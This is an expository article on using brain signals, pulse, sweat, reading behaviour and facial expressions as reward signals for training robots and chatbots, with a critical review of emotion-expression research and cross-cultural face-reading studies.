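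In the braking test, this car scored 79 out of 100. A car trained on 2,000 comparisons of video clips, which took three people about ten hours, scored 66, and a car with no human feedback scored 16. On left turns, the three cars scored 57, 49 and 45. Each score is an average over five training runs. Scores varied so much between runs (79 ± 31 and 66 ± 39 for braking) that this car's lead over the one trained on clip comparisons could be due to chance. Zhuang and colleagues didn't test a network trained to spot a braking car without EEG, which might have helped just as much.

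Surprising events can trigger a P3 even when they have nothing to do with the task, so a P3 isn't a sign of disapproval. In this experiment, it followed something another car did, not a mistake by the agent. Penalizing the agent for P3s steers it away from situations that demand sudden effort from a driver. That suits collision avoidance, but a robot trained not to surprise people would also avoid surprising them pleasantly.

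### Blood oxygen in the front of the brain

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. A headband shines infrared light through the forehead and detects the returning light, which varies with the oxygen content of the blood in the front of the brain. Active areas receive more oxygen-rich blood, but the signal lags by about 5 to 7 seconds, and a robot may have started another action by then. But fNIRS tolerates movement better than EEG does, and researchers use it to follow slower states such as attention and mental effort.

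In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), Santaniello, Russell and colleagues tested whether the fNIRS signal reflects how well an agent is performing. They recorded 25 people aged 19 to 27 who watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander or the bird in Flappy Bird. In the watching sessions, the agent started well and then began to fail. For example, moving the arm smoothly to the wrong place counted as suboptimal, while jerking it about and throwing the block counted as worst-case. The researchers then used a classifier to estimate the agent's performance from the fNIRS signal.

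The researchers scored the classifier with F1, which is high only if the classifier finds most of the examples of a category and rarely puts other examples in it. The figures below for new people are averages over the six combinations of task and role.

| F1 score | Good or bad | Good, suboptimal or worst-case |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 33% |
| People whose data it had trained on | 67% | 46% |
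| New people | 49% | 29% |
| New people, after adjustment | 55% | 41% |

For a new person, the classifier was no better than guessing. Adjusting it with about a fifth of that person's recordings raised its scores only slightly above chance. Classifiers trained on a single person did much better on that person's remaining data (79% and 75%), but they didn't work on other people.

Models that estimated how far each action was from a good one had the same problem. They explained about 80% of the variation for familiar people, but in the most successful condition with a new person, controlling the lunar lander, they explained 1%, or 23% after adjustment.

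The way the researchers divided the recordings may explain some of the high scores for familiar people. They used windows of 5 to 7 seconds, each starting only 1 or 2 seconds after the last, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. If neighbouring windows were split between the training and test data, the classifier could have recognised particular moments instead of a general response to failure. The group's first report, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), gave higher scores, 77% for two categories and 72% for three, but most of its models also struggled with new people and new tasks.

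### Using blood oxygen to change a policy

Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, then used the decoded signal to train a new policy. They trained it on recordings of 21 people who had watched or controlled the simulated arm. Each recorded step contained the state, the arm's action, the reward and the person's brain signal.

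They tried using the decoder's verdict on a step to change one of three quantities: the reward, the Q-value (the agent's estimate of the total future reward from an action), or the step's priority, which determines how often the agent learns from it again. When the decoder sorts steps into categories, the new value is

n = (x + cμ) × β

where x is the original value, c is the decoder's confidence, μ is the typical value for a step in the predicted category, and β sets the strength of the change.

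Changing the Q-value clearly improved learning, changing the priority helped a little, and changing the reward had almost no effect. The researchers believe changing the Q-value worked best because Q-values influence the policy most directly. The recordings helped most at the start of training. Once the arm was succeeding in more than about 20% of attempts, the brain signal no longer improved learning.

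Extra reward had only a weak effect in the fNIRS study, whereas in the EEG study the arm learned almost nothing without it. The reward may have mattered less in the fNIRS study because its algorithm also learns from failed attempts, by treating the place where the block ended up as if it had been the goal.

The fNIRS study also showed that the gains from changing the Q-value depended on the decoder's accuracy, which the EEG studies did not test. When the researchers flipped some of the decoder's outputs at random, the gains shrank.

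However, the decoder was trained on labels that rated the arm's actions against policies that could already do the task. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may not match what the participant thought. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a robot can learn a person's preferences this way, especially when they differ from the standard solution. It is also unclear whether the method would work for a new user, because the decoder was trained on data from all the available participants, and the 2025 classifiers couldn't decode new users' signals.

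### A predicted pulse as a reward

The heart and skin respond to danger through the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for sudden effort. When a person is frightened, this system diverts blood from the fingers and toes to the muscles and vital organs. A light sensor on a fingertip registers this as smaller pulse waves. The change takes seconds, but it can begin before an accident. In one driving simulator recording, the pulse waves began to shrink before the driver hit a wall.

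McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used this response to train a simulated car, before they worked on the car that followed predicted smiles. Four people drove through a virtual maze for about 20 minutes each with a sensor on one finger. A network learned to predict the size of their pulse waves from the view ahead, on a scale from 0 to 1, where low values indicate stress. The car's reward was

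λr + (1 − λ)v

where r is the reward for the task, v is the predicted pulse size, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the balance. In an invented example, the network predicts 0.8 on open ground and 0.2 in a narrow gap. With λ at 0.5, the car loses 0.3 points per step by entering the gap, even if it never touches a wall. An ordinary collision penalty would tell it nothing until it crashed.

McDuff and Kapoor combined predicted pulse with task rewards for speed, for distance from the start and for reaching a goal. On all three tasks, a suitable mixture led to faster learning than either one alone. They also report fewer collisions during training.

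The network's predictions were much closer to the drivers' real pulse than random numbers were, but this is a weak test, because a network that always predicted the driver's average would also pass it. For the car itself, the researchers used the network trained on one driver, a 31-year-old man who had found the task very stressful. The networks predicted his pulse less accurately than any other driver's.

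The method doesn't need to identify what the driver felt, because most things that raise a driver's stress in a maze full of walls are good reasons to steer away. The signal would be harder to interpret in a house, where the owner's pulse also changes when she climbs the stairs, drinks coffee or watches a football match.

### Whether bodily responses identify emotions

A robot could better interpret its owner's pulse if it could recognise fear, anger or delight from bodily signals. These signals come from the autonomic nervous system, which includes the sympathetic nervous system and controls the heart, blood vessels, sweat glands and other organs without conscious effort. Psychologists disagree about whether each emotion produces its own pattern of autonomic activity.

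*Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls the idea that each emotion has its own bodily pattern the "fingerprints hypothesis". In its strict form, the hypothesis is that every instance of fear has the same underlying pattern, and that differences between instances come from noise, from people's efforts to control their feelings, or from the difficulty of causing strong emotions in a laboratory. A looser form allows instances to vary around a typical pattern that is distinctive enough to identify the emotion. The opposing view is that variation is part of what an emotion is. An angry person may shout, sulk or walk away, and on this view there is no reason to expect the same bodily response each time.

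In 2018, Siegel and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, on whether emotions have distinct autonomic patterns. According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, it could not confirm that they do. The body can still react during an emotion, but if heart rate rises in both fear and anger, a robot can't use that rise to determine which of the two the person feels.

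Kreibig's 2010 review is a well-known defence of the view that different emotions produce distinct patterns of bodily activity. One argument for this view is that combinations of measures matter more than any single one, since two emotions that both speed up the heart might still differ in breathing or blood flow. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* offers some newer support. The researchers showed healthy older adults film clips meant to cause five emotions, and certain combinations of bodily activity occurred more often during some clips than others. But everyone saw the clips in the same order, so fatigue or the order itself may have contributed to the differences. Most of the participants were also highly educated and White.

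Software that can sort bodily recordings by emotion doesn't settle the argument either. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* describes how researchers usually choose clips or scenarios that separate the emotions as clearly as possible, then train a classifier to find the difference. The classifier may learn what distinguishes these frightening clips from the sad ones without finding anything common to all instances of fear.

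The negative result of the meta-analysis matters more for training an agent than success with particular clips, because a household robot would need patterns that hold for its owner in situations no researcher has selected.

### Why sweat indicates arousal but not pleasure

A robot wouldn't need to identify specific emotions if it could tell whether a reaction was pleasant or unpleasant, which is called its valence. Skin conductance, measured with two electrodes on the fingers or palm, is how easily a small current passes through the skin, which depends on sweat. It can't show valence because it rises after both exciting and alarming events, typically starting one to three seconds later.

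Sympathetic nerves control the sweat glands and become more active with arousal, whether from fear, excitement or effort. No opposing nerves reduce sweating when an event is pleasant. Sweating can therefore increase after either a near miss or a good joke, and an agent penalized for every increase would learn to avoid both.

*Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* lists pupil dilation and skin conductance as measures of arousal, and links heart rate, the startle reflex and facial muscle activity more closely to valence. Heart rate would still be hard for a home robot to use, because climbing stairs can change it more than mild annoyance does. Skin conductance might be more useful for detecting when something affected the owner. The robot could then find out whether she liked it by looking at her face or asking her.

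### Learning from how people read

Chatbot users' reading behaviour is easier to record than their pulse. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and examines whether mouse and eye movements can reveal the preferences of everyone else.

The IFLLM data set contains 1,336 conversations with 59 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The workers chose topics they wanted to learn about and asked at least three questions on each. In 695 of the conversations, they saw answers from two language models side by side and marked the one they preferred. The data set also includes the position of each worker's mouse and a webcam-based estimate of where they were looking, both recorded about ten times a second.

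The researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict the preferred answer. Its inputs included the length of each answer, how long people spent on it and how far they read. They then used its predictions to train eight small language models to favour the answers people seemed to prefer. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the results on a scale from 1 to 10.

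| Reward model | Preferences predicted correctly | Gain in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers only | 55% | 0.12 points |
| With gaze but no mouse | 61% | 0.11 points |
| With mouse but no gaze | 63% | 0.35 points |
| With both | 64% | 0.19 points |

Combining gaze and mouse data predicted preferences most accurately, at 64%, but the version without gaze produced the best language models, nearly tripling the gain in quality. The researchers suspect that the combined version had learned some of the noise in the eye tracking. The workers' own stated preferences led to a gain of only 0.11 points, possibly because they didn't show how confident each worker was, so the training treated every preference as equally certain.

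The 64% is probably too high as well. The researchers selected the 50 most useful inputs using all the data, including the data they later tested the classifier on. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%. Also, 27 people completed 80% of the tasks, so the result depends heavily on the habits of a small group.

The method also worked much better for comparing two answers than for judging one at a time, which is how chatbots usually present them. The model explained only about 5% of the variation in the 1-to-5 scores that people gave to single answers.

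Mouse movements were most informative for long answers, because people had to move the mouse over the text to scroll. The movements therefore showed how far people had read, and people tended to read further in an answer they liked. They may not make the same movements on a phone or on a page with a different layout. Reading time can also mislead, since people may spend longer on an answer because it is confusing.

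### Speed, specificity, calibration and faking

The signals have different weaknesses, so the best choice depends on what the agent has to learn.

| Signal | Speed | What it mainly indicates | Calibration for each person | Ease of faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-related potential | Under a second | A perceived mistake | Helpful, especially where a shared decoder fails | Hard |
| fNIRS | 5–7 seconds | Attention, effort and perhaps agent failure | Necessary, and often not enough | Fairly hard |
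| Pulse size | Seconds | Stress or arousal | Probably necessary | Possible indirectly |
| Skin conductance | 1–3 seconds | Arousal | Necessary, because baselines differ | Possible indirectly |
| Gaze | Fraction of a second | Attention | Needed at the start of each session | Easy |
| Mouse | Fraction of a second | Attention and reading progress | Little | Very easy |

The error-related potential is the most specific of these signals, but it can only indicate that something looked wrong to the person. Its absence doesn't mean they were pleased, because they may have been bored or not paying attention. An agent trained on this signal alone could do well by behaving predictably and never trying anything its owner might enjoy.

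The ratings for faking are rough estimates, because the training experiments didn't ask people to deceive the agent. Someone who wants to influence a chatbot can scroll to the end of an answer, but few people could produce an error-related potential on command, though they could suppress it by not paying attention. People can also change their pulse or sweating indirectly, by exercising, altering their breathing or thinking about something upsetting. Most owners would have little reason to, but someone trying to stay calm in front of a robot may weaken the signal without meaning to mislead it.

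## How well a face shows what a person feels

A smile is easier to record than a pulse or a brain wave, and most people believe they know what a smile means. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) write in *The emotion–facial expression link* that the developers of several expression-reading programs have assumed that faces match feelings, although psychologists still dispute this. The dispute matters even among people who share a culture, because a robot that learns from its owner's face depends on how closely that face matches her feelings.

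### Two theories of facial expression

According to the *basic emotion view*, whose best-known advocate is the psychologist Paul Ekman, a few emotions each have an evolved expression that all humans share. The usual list is happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Each has a typical pattern of action units, called a prototype. The prototype for happiness combines unit 12, the lip movement of a smile, with unit 6, which raises the cheeks. Supporters of this view expect some variation around the prototype. They attribute larger departures to causes other than the emotion, such as *display rules*, the social norms about which expressions to show, hide or exaggerate, and in front of whom.

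The *behavioural ecology view*, which Alan Fridlund set out in a 1994 book, treats facial displays as tools for influencing other people, not as readouts of feeling. A smile can invite someone to stay and a scowl can warn them off, whatever the person making the face feels. Faces and feelings may still match, because someone who enjoys a guest's company usually also wants the guest to stay, and so has a reason to smile.

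The basic emotion view predicts that a person's face should match her feelings best when she is alone, because she has nobody to hide them from. The behavioural ecology view predicts that she should show little when alone, because she has nobody to influence. It also predicts that she should show more in front of an audience, and that her displays should depend on who is watching. Fridlund allows one exception, which is that people who are physically alone may smile at someone they imagine. This makes his theory harder to test, because an experimenter can't stop a participant who is alone from thinking of a friend.

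If the basic emotion view is right, the designer of a household robot should have it read its owner's face when she thinks nobody is looking. If the behavioural ecology view is right, her face will probably reveal little at such moments, and her smiles will become signals of approval aimed at the robot once she starts to treat it as company.

Anatomy supports the view that facial expressions are partly involuntary and partly voluntary. Dawel and colleagues describe an involuntary and a voluntary system of nerves that control the face. Some patients with brain damage can pose a smile when asked but don't smile at a pleasant event, while others smile at the event but can't pose a smile. The two systems work together in healthy people, so Dawel and colleagues think expressions that purely reflect emotion are rare.

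### How often the expected face appears

In a typical experiment, people watch a film clip or experience an event that should cause a particular emotion. They report what they felt, and researchers code their facial movements from video. Barrett and colleagues grade the results by reliability, which is how often people who feel an emotion make the expected expression. They count a rate of 70–90% as strong evidence for the common belief that each emotion has its own expression, 40–69% as moderate and 20–39% as weak. By that standard, studies of spontaneous expressions provide weak evidence for the belief.

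*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) is the largest statistical summary of the evidence. In studies that looked for the complete expected expression, it accompanied the emotion in 13% of cases on average. Counting partial expressions as well raised the figure to 23%. In studies that measured intensity, the correlation between the strength of the feeling and the strength of the expected expression averaged 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

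Durán and Fernández-Dols conclude that these emotions do not reliably come with their predicted expressions. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), concludes the opposite from the same numbers. It points out that the link between emotion and expression is up to 50% stronger than a typical finding in social psychology, and stronger than about three quarters of the effects that earlier meta-analyses had found in social and personality research. It also objects that the main analyses left out studies of amusement and studies that compared different reactions from the same person, and argues that including them would have made the link stronger.

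Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings and facial expressions are related, but it is a poor basis for judging what a particular face shows. If both measures follow a bell curve, software that guesses from an expression whether someone's feeling is stronger or weaker than the median will be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

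The true correlation could be somewhat higher than 0.30, because people misjudge or misreport their feelings and coders miss facial movements. If each measure correlated only 0.7 with a repeat of itself, a true correlation of 0.43 would appear as 0.30. There is no better measure of emotion to check this against, since bodily signals don't reliably identify particular emotions either. Researchers have to rely on what participants report, what observers think, or assumptions about what a film clip makes people feel.

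### Smiles track amusement better than other pleasures

Averages over six emotions hide large differences between them. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013) reviews laboratory experiments one emotion at a time. The researchers consider correlations within a person the most informative. Such a correlation shows, for example, whether someone smiles more at the jokes she finds funnier, whereas a correlation between people shows whether those who report more amusement also smile more than others. An AI agent learning from one person's expressions would need the within-person correlation.

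| Feeling | Average correlation within a person |
|---|---|
| Amusement | 0.56 to 0.73 |
| Other pleasant feelings | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Surprise | 0.46 |
| Disgust | 0.04 to 0.35 |
| Sadness | 0.24 in one study, 0.74 in another |
| Anger | 0.19 |
| Fear | 0.06 to 0.11 |

Several of these rows are based on only one or two studies. The high figure for sadness came from a film of a crying woman, so some viewers may simply have copied her expression. The figures for amusement are based on seven studies, which used several methods, including observers' ratings, coded action units and electrodes over the smile muscle.

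The gap between the first two rows is a problem for using smiles as a reward. In the studies of other pleasant feelings, people mostly looked at pleasant pictures, heard pleasant sounds, read pleasant words or imagined happy scenes. They enjoyed some more than others, but the activity of their smile muscles barely varied with their enjoyment. A good cup of coffee or a tidy desk is probably more like a pleasant picture than a joke. A robot that counts smiles would therefore get a fairly clear signal of how funny it is but a much weaker signal of how useful it is.

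### Surprise and frowns

Reisenzein et al. (2006) chose surprise for a series of experiments because it seemed as good an example of a basic emotion as any, and experimenters can easily cause it and control exactly when it starts. The expected expression consists of raised eyebrows, widened eyes and an open mouth. Across the experiments in the 2013 review, between 0% and 8% of participants showed all three. In one experiment, participants left the laboratory and found themselves in a strange room that hadn't been there before. Even then, only 21–33% showed any given part of the expression.

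The pattern was similar for unpleasant emotions. In a study with a frightening film, nobody showed the complete fear expression, and only 18% showed part of it. When experimenters had a child cheat schoolchildren out of a game and a prize, an average of 4% of the cheated children showed an angry face.

People often lower their brows when they are sad, angry or afraid. They also do so when disgusted and sometimes when surprised. Reisenzein and colleagues therefore think a lowered brow indicates something these states share, such as an unpleasant feeling, a frustrated goal or mental effort.

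Research on babies supports this reading. In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave seven-month-olds a biscuit, took it away, and described their scowls as anger. Members of the same team later concluded that the scowls went with unpleasantness and distress in general. Display rules can't explain the result, because babies that young don't control their expressions deliberately.

An agent that only needs to tell good from bad may not need to distinguish anger from sadness. A frown might therefore be more useful to it than the theory's critics suggest, and frowns were among the better indicators in Cui and colleagues' Robotaxi experiment. But people also frown from mental effort. If an owner is doing a crossword while a robot dusts around her, she may be frowning at the crossword rather than the dusting.

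### Professional actors

People asked to pose an emotion make faces closer to the prototypical expression than people who feel it do. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the poses may show what people believe about expressions, and that these beliefs may be stereotypes. The instructions probably contribute, because a prompt as brief as "you are angry" invites a simple expression. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, participants could reproduce all the standard expressions when they copied photographs. When they worked from written scenarios, the intended emotion stood out most clearly only for happiness and surprise.

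Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, used richer prompts and more skilled performers. They studied 604 photographs by Howard Schatz, who had given well-known actors detailed situations to play, such as a biker who walks out of a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. The researchers asked 839 people to rate the written situations, without the photographs, for 13 emotions, and assigned each situation to the emotion with the highest rating. Three trained coders recorded which action units each actor used.

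To compare an actor's face with the prototype for an emotion, the researchers calculated a match score:

m = 2 × (action units in both) ÷ (action units in the actor's face + action units in the prototype)

Suppose the prototype for happiness is units 6 and 12. An actor who shows both and also parts her lips (unit 25) shares two units with the prototype, so m = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. An actor who shows units 12, 25 and 26 (a dropped jaw) shares one, so m = 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. The researchers counted scores of 0.4 to 0.7 as moderate.

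The median score was 0.50 for happiness and 0.44 for both fear and surprise. Awe scored 0.63, but that was based on only two situations. All other emotions scored below 0.4. The actors scowled in only about 30% of the angry situations.

The researchers also calculated how often a face that matched the prototype for one emotion went with a situation that evoked another. Of the nine emotions they could test, anger had the lowest rate, at 48%. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderate results on both measures.

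Le Mau and colleagues call the second measure specificity, but they calculated it from the share of scowls that were false alarms, whereas specificity is usually calculated from the moments without anger. That share is the relevant one for an app that infers anger from a scowl, but it depends on how common anger is. Anger accounted for 128 of the 604 situations, and a scowl would be a worse sign of anger in a household where people are rarely angry.

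The emotions in Schatz's photographs were acted, so the photographs can't show how faces move during real emotions. The actors also knew that they were posing for a camera, and readers of Schatz's books could see the written situation next to the face, so the face didn't have to convey the emotion by itself. The study is stronger evidence against the narrower claim that each emotion has one expression that everybody recognises. If that were true, actors, whose job is to convey emotions, would presumably use those expressions more often.

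### Smiling at people

In 1979, Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston published a field study of smiling in a bowling alley. Bowlers face the pins when the ball hits them and turn round to their companions only afterwards, so they see the result before they face other people. The study reported that bowlers often smiled when they were looking at or talking to others, but not necessarily after a good score. They rarely smiled while still facing the pins.

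The researchers inferred the bowlers' pleasure from their scores rather than asking them, and a bowler might still be concentrating while she watches the pins. Kraut and Johnston also observed ice hockey fans, who smiled both when they were interacting with other people and when the game went their team's way. Success can therefore make people smile, but they smile more consistently when they are interacting with others.

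Barrett and colleagues describe two later studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Contact with an audience predicted a smile with raised cheeks better than the winner's reported happiness did. In the first study, 8 of 55 winners smiled this way, compared with 25 of 119 in the second. All 8 in the first study were interacting with someone at the time. An earlier study of judo athletes, by David Matsumoto and Bob Willingham, had supported the basic emotion view, and Barrett and colleagues treat the disagreement as a sign that results from natural settings don't replicate well.

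In the laboratory, experimenters can vary who is present while keeping the joke the same. According to Reisenzein and colleagues, people usually smile and laugh more at something funny when another person is present, especially a friend, even if they don't report being more amused. This fits the behavioural ecology view well and contradicts the idea that an audience mainly makes people hide their amusement.

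Other emotions don't follow the same rule. Company made no difference to expressions of surprise, although on the behavioural ecology view it should have increased them. Company increased expressions of sadness and disgust in some experiments and reduced them in others. Reisenzein and colleagues conclude that no current theory explains the whole pattern.

A robot that learned from smiles might serve the same snacks in the same way on a quiet Tuesday and at a party on Saturday, and get far more smiles at the party. Unless its software corrected for the number of people in the room, the robot would learn that whatever it did at parties was good.

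### Smiling when frustrated

People also smile when they are frustrated. In 2012, Ehsan Hoque, Daniel McDuff and Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared acted frustration with real frustration. About one in ten people smiled when asked to act frustrated, but about nine in ten smiled during a frustrating task, even though they reported being frustrated.

A program trained on actors would therefore learn almost the reverse of what it needs. It would associate frustration with not smiling, and so misread real users who smile when they are frustrated. If a robot's reward model counted those smiles as approval, it would reward the failures that caused them. The experiment offers one explanation for the result in Robotaxi, where observers' smiles were not strongly associated with either good or bad events. But it used a single frustrating task, so it can't establish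 how often people smile in frustration in daily life.

### The Duchenne smile

One proposed solution is to count only sincere smiles. In the nineteenth century, the French neurologist Guillaume Duchenne described a smile that uses the muscle around the eyes as well as the muscle that pulls up the corners of the lips. The eye muscle raises the cheeks and wrinkles the skin at the outer corners of the eyes. Many psychologists have since treated this *Duchenne smile* as a spontaneous sign of real happiness, and a smile of the mouth alone as merely polite.

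The experiments in Reisenzein and colleagues' review show how often amused people actually produce it.

| What amused people | Smiled | Duchenne smile |
|---|---|---|
| A joke | 57% | 23% |
| Being tickled | 61% | 15% |
| Having to pose their faces on instruction | 82% | 36% |
| A clowning experimenter | 100% | 100% |

The third row covers only participants who felt more amused than embarrassed. The result for the clowning experimenter shows that a Duchenne smile can be universal when something is funny enough. With ordinary jokes, an agent that counted only Duchenne smiles would discard 60% of smiles, many of them probably from people who were amused.

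Keeping only Duchenne smiles loses some smiles without ensuring that the rest are sincere. Barrett and colleagues cite experiments in which people deliberately produced Duchenne smiles without being happy, and evidence that the smile often signals friendliness or submission. The winning judo fighters produced it mainly for an audience.

Anatomy may explain part of this. Many facial muscles can't move independently, and a broad smile tends to push the cheeks up whatever the person feels, so wrinkles around the eyes may mainly indicate that a smile is large. Large smiles could still be a better sign of amusement than small ones, since a person smiles more broadly when more amused, but an agent can measure the size of a smile without classifying it as real or false.

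### The defenders' replies

Supporters of the basic emotion view have several explanations for the low figures, one of which is that laboratory emotions are too weak to show on the face. A film clip about an accident may cause only mild disgust and no visible expression, whereas the real accident would cause disgust strong enough to show.

Reisenzein and colleagues list several results that count against weak emotion as a general explanation for the mismatch between faces and feelings. Electrodes on the face can detect muscle activity too slight to see, but they don't reveal a closer match. Moderate amusement readily produces smiles. In direct tests, the match improved with intensity for amusement but not for surprise or sadness. In the study of actors, faces resembled the prototypes no more closely in the 444 most intense situations than in the whole set. False alarms were more common in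 the intense situations, averaging 77% compared with 58% in the whole set, partly because the intense situations tended to evoke several emotions at once.

Strong feelings outside the laboratory do sometimes show clearly. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* reports that, in competitive tennis matches, the strength of a player's feeling and the strength of their expression had a within-player correlation of 0.58 after points won and 0.64 after points lost. These correlations are about as high as those for amusement. Independent coders also judged whether a player had shown a positive reaction to winning a point, and each extra step on the scale of felt intensity nearly doubled the odds that they saw one. However, tennis players have opponents and often spectators to impress, so the result fits both theories.

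*Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* describes a study in which 29 people in a quiet setting watched films meant to cause surprise, amusement, disgust and sadness. The researchers tested whether the feelings people reported could predict each of 20 facial action units. Reported feelings predicted only the inner brow raiser, the lid tightener and the upper lip raiser, and not the lip movement of a smile. With so few participants, the researchers could easily have missed a real link, but the result doesn't fit the prediction that faces show feelings most accurately when people are alone.

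People sometimes hide their feelings according to display rules, but this can't explain why participants' faces usually match their feelings poorly even when they are alone, or why amused people smile more in company.

In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, defenders Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. They argue that researchers should also study the voice, gaze, head movements, posture and touch, and follow how an expression unfolds over time. Photographs don't capture most of this. Le Mau and colleagues, for example, couldn't code the tilted head that is part of the prototypes for pride and shame.

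Hoque and colleagues' experiment supports the point about time. Human viewers often mistook the frustrated smiles for delighted ones, but software that tracked how each smile grew and faded distinguished them well. Delighted smiles tended to build gradually, while frustrated ones came and went quickly. The software had only two situations to tell apart, so it may have learned cues specific to those situations that wouldn't carry over to a kitchen.

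In Durán and Fernández-Dols' analysis, accepting partial expressions raised the rate at which people feeling an emotion showed the expected expression from 13% to 23%. It must also have increased how often people showed a qualifying expression without feeling the emotion, but most studies don't report that number. A test that counts any raised eyebrow as surprise will miss few surprised people, but it will also count people who raise their eyebrows to greet a friend.

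A person who sees a scowl usually knows what has just happened. Le Mau and colleagues asked 842 people to rate the actors' faces alone and 845 others to rate them together with the written situation. Ratings of the face with its situation had a median correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the situation alone and 0.66 with ratings of the face alone. The situation influenced the ratings more than the face did for every emotion except anger.

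These figures describe observers' conclusions rather than people's actual feelings, but they suggest that context would help by letting a robot use what it has already learned about people. A robot that has just spilled soup on the carpet can use that context to interpret its owner's smile as exasperation, but only if it already has the information that people dislike soup on carpets. Better information about the situation makes the robot rely less on her face, so it can learn less from her face about unexpected preferences. Designers who add context may get more accurate predictions and still learn little about how this owner differs from other people.

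Some of the disagreement also arises because each side attacks a simplified version of the other's view. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, an essay on both researchers' work, argues that the two contradict each other much less than they think. Barrett and colleagues agree that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, and Keltner and Cordaro agree that no facial pattern accompanies every instance of an emotion. In 2025, Dawel and colleagues still described the link between facial expressions and emotions as weak and variable.

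### One smile and many smiles

The correlations between feelings and smiles within a person can be used to estimate how much a robot could learn from its owner's smiles. For amusement, they average about 0.65. If feelings and smiles both follow a bell curve, a robot with that correlation to work from would be right about 73% of the time when it used a single smile to judge whether its owner was more amused than usual. For other pleasant feelings, a reasonable middle value is 0.2, which lowers the robot's accuracy to 56%. That is too close to guessing for the robot to act on one smile, but it could respond to the smile by asking her how she feels.

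Averaging over many smiles can be more reliable than reading one. Suppose a robot has two ways of doing a chore, and its user enjoys one more than the other by half the usual standard deviation in her enjoyment. If the correlation between her smiling and her enjoyment is 0.65, the difference between her average smiles for the two methods would reach twice its standard error after about 75 occasions of each. If the correlation is 0.2, it would take about 800 of each. A robot that makes coffee twice a day, alternating between two methods, would need more than two years to collect that many.

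Even then, the comparison only works if everything else that affects her smiles is the same for both methods. Guests would have to be present equally often, and neither method could be funnier or more frustrating than the other. The robot could make the guests' presence roughly equal by choosing between the methods at random each time. Randomising wouldn't help if one method itself caused the misleading smiles, as with the robot that keeps dropping spoons.

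## Whether people in different cultures read faces the same way

A company that sells household robots in Boston, Osaka and Nairobi will probably train its face-reading software on labelled photographs. If people in these cities read the same photograph differently, the labels will suit some owners better than others. Since the 1960s, psychologists have compared how people in different cultures read faces, mainly to test the basic emotion view. Most of the people in the photographs were posing, so agreement between cultures would show that labels from one country can be used in another, but it would not make faces better evidence of what people feel.

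### The first experiments

Ekman, Sorenson and Friesen showed photographs of faces to viewers in the United States, Brazil, Japan, New Guinea (the Fore) and Borneo (the Sadong) for *Pan-Cultural Elements in Facial Displays of Emotion* (1969). The viewers chose one of six emotion words for each face, so random guesses would be right 17% of the time. Some of the results are below, as reprinted in Penn State's *Chapter 3*, a textbook chapter on theories of emotion.

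| Expected answer | United States | Japan | Fore, in Pidgin | Fore, in their own language | Sadong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 97% | 87% | 99% | 82% | 92% |
| Fear | 88% | 71% | 46% | 54% | 40% |
| Anger | 69% | 63% | 56% | 50% | 64% |
| Sadness | 73% | 74% | 55% | – | 52% |
| Surprise | 91% | 87% | 38% | – | 36% |
| Disgust or contempt | 82% | 82% | 29% | 44% | – |

A dash means the expected answer was not among the most common ones. Of the Fore who answered in their own language, 56% called the sad faces angry and 45% called the surprised faces afraid.

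Ekman and colleagues concluded that people everywhere associate the same facial movements with the same primary emotions. They also reported that agreement was higher in the literate groups. The figures for happiness support their conclusion well. For most other emotions, the Fore and the Sadong did better than guessing, but often about half or more of them gave a different answer.

Carroll Izard ran similar experiments at the same time and also found high agreement. Ekman (1993) recalls that the psychologist Silvan Tomkins advised both men without telling either about the other, and counts their results as independent replications. The two sets of experiments had separate researchers and viewers, but both used photographs from Tomkins' own collection, so the faces were not fully independent.

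### The Fore and the stories

People in Japan or Brazil could have learned Western expressions from films. To rule this out, Ekman and Friesen tested Fore people who had seen little of the outside world (*Constants across cultures in the face and emotion*, 1971). They also changed the task, so that participants heard a short story and chose the photograph that matched it. Adults chose from three photographs and children from two, so adults would be right 33% of the time by guessing and children 50%.

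In the sadness story, a person's child has died and they feel very sad. One of the disgust stories is about a bad smell. In the fear story, which is much longer, a person sits alone in a house with no knife, axe or bow, and a wild pig stands in the doorway and won't leave. According to Pacific University's *Ekman & Friesen (1971) Critique*, a Fore assistant read the stories aloud with instructions to limit prompting, while the researcher who wrote down the answers looked away to avoid giving hints.

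The researchers varied the wrong photographs, so each story has a range of results.

| Story | Adults who chose the expected face |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 86–100% |
| Anger | 82–87% |
| Disgust | 77–89% |
| Sadness | 69–87% |
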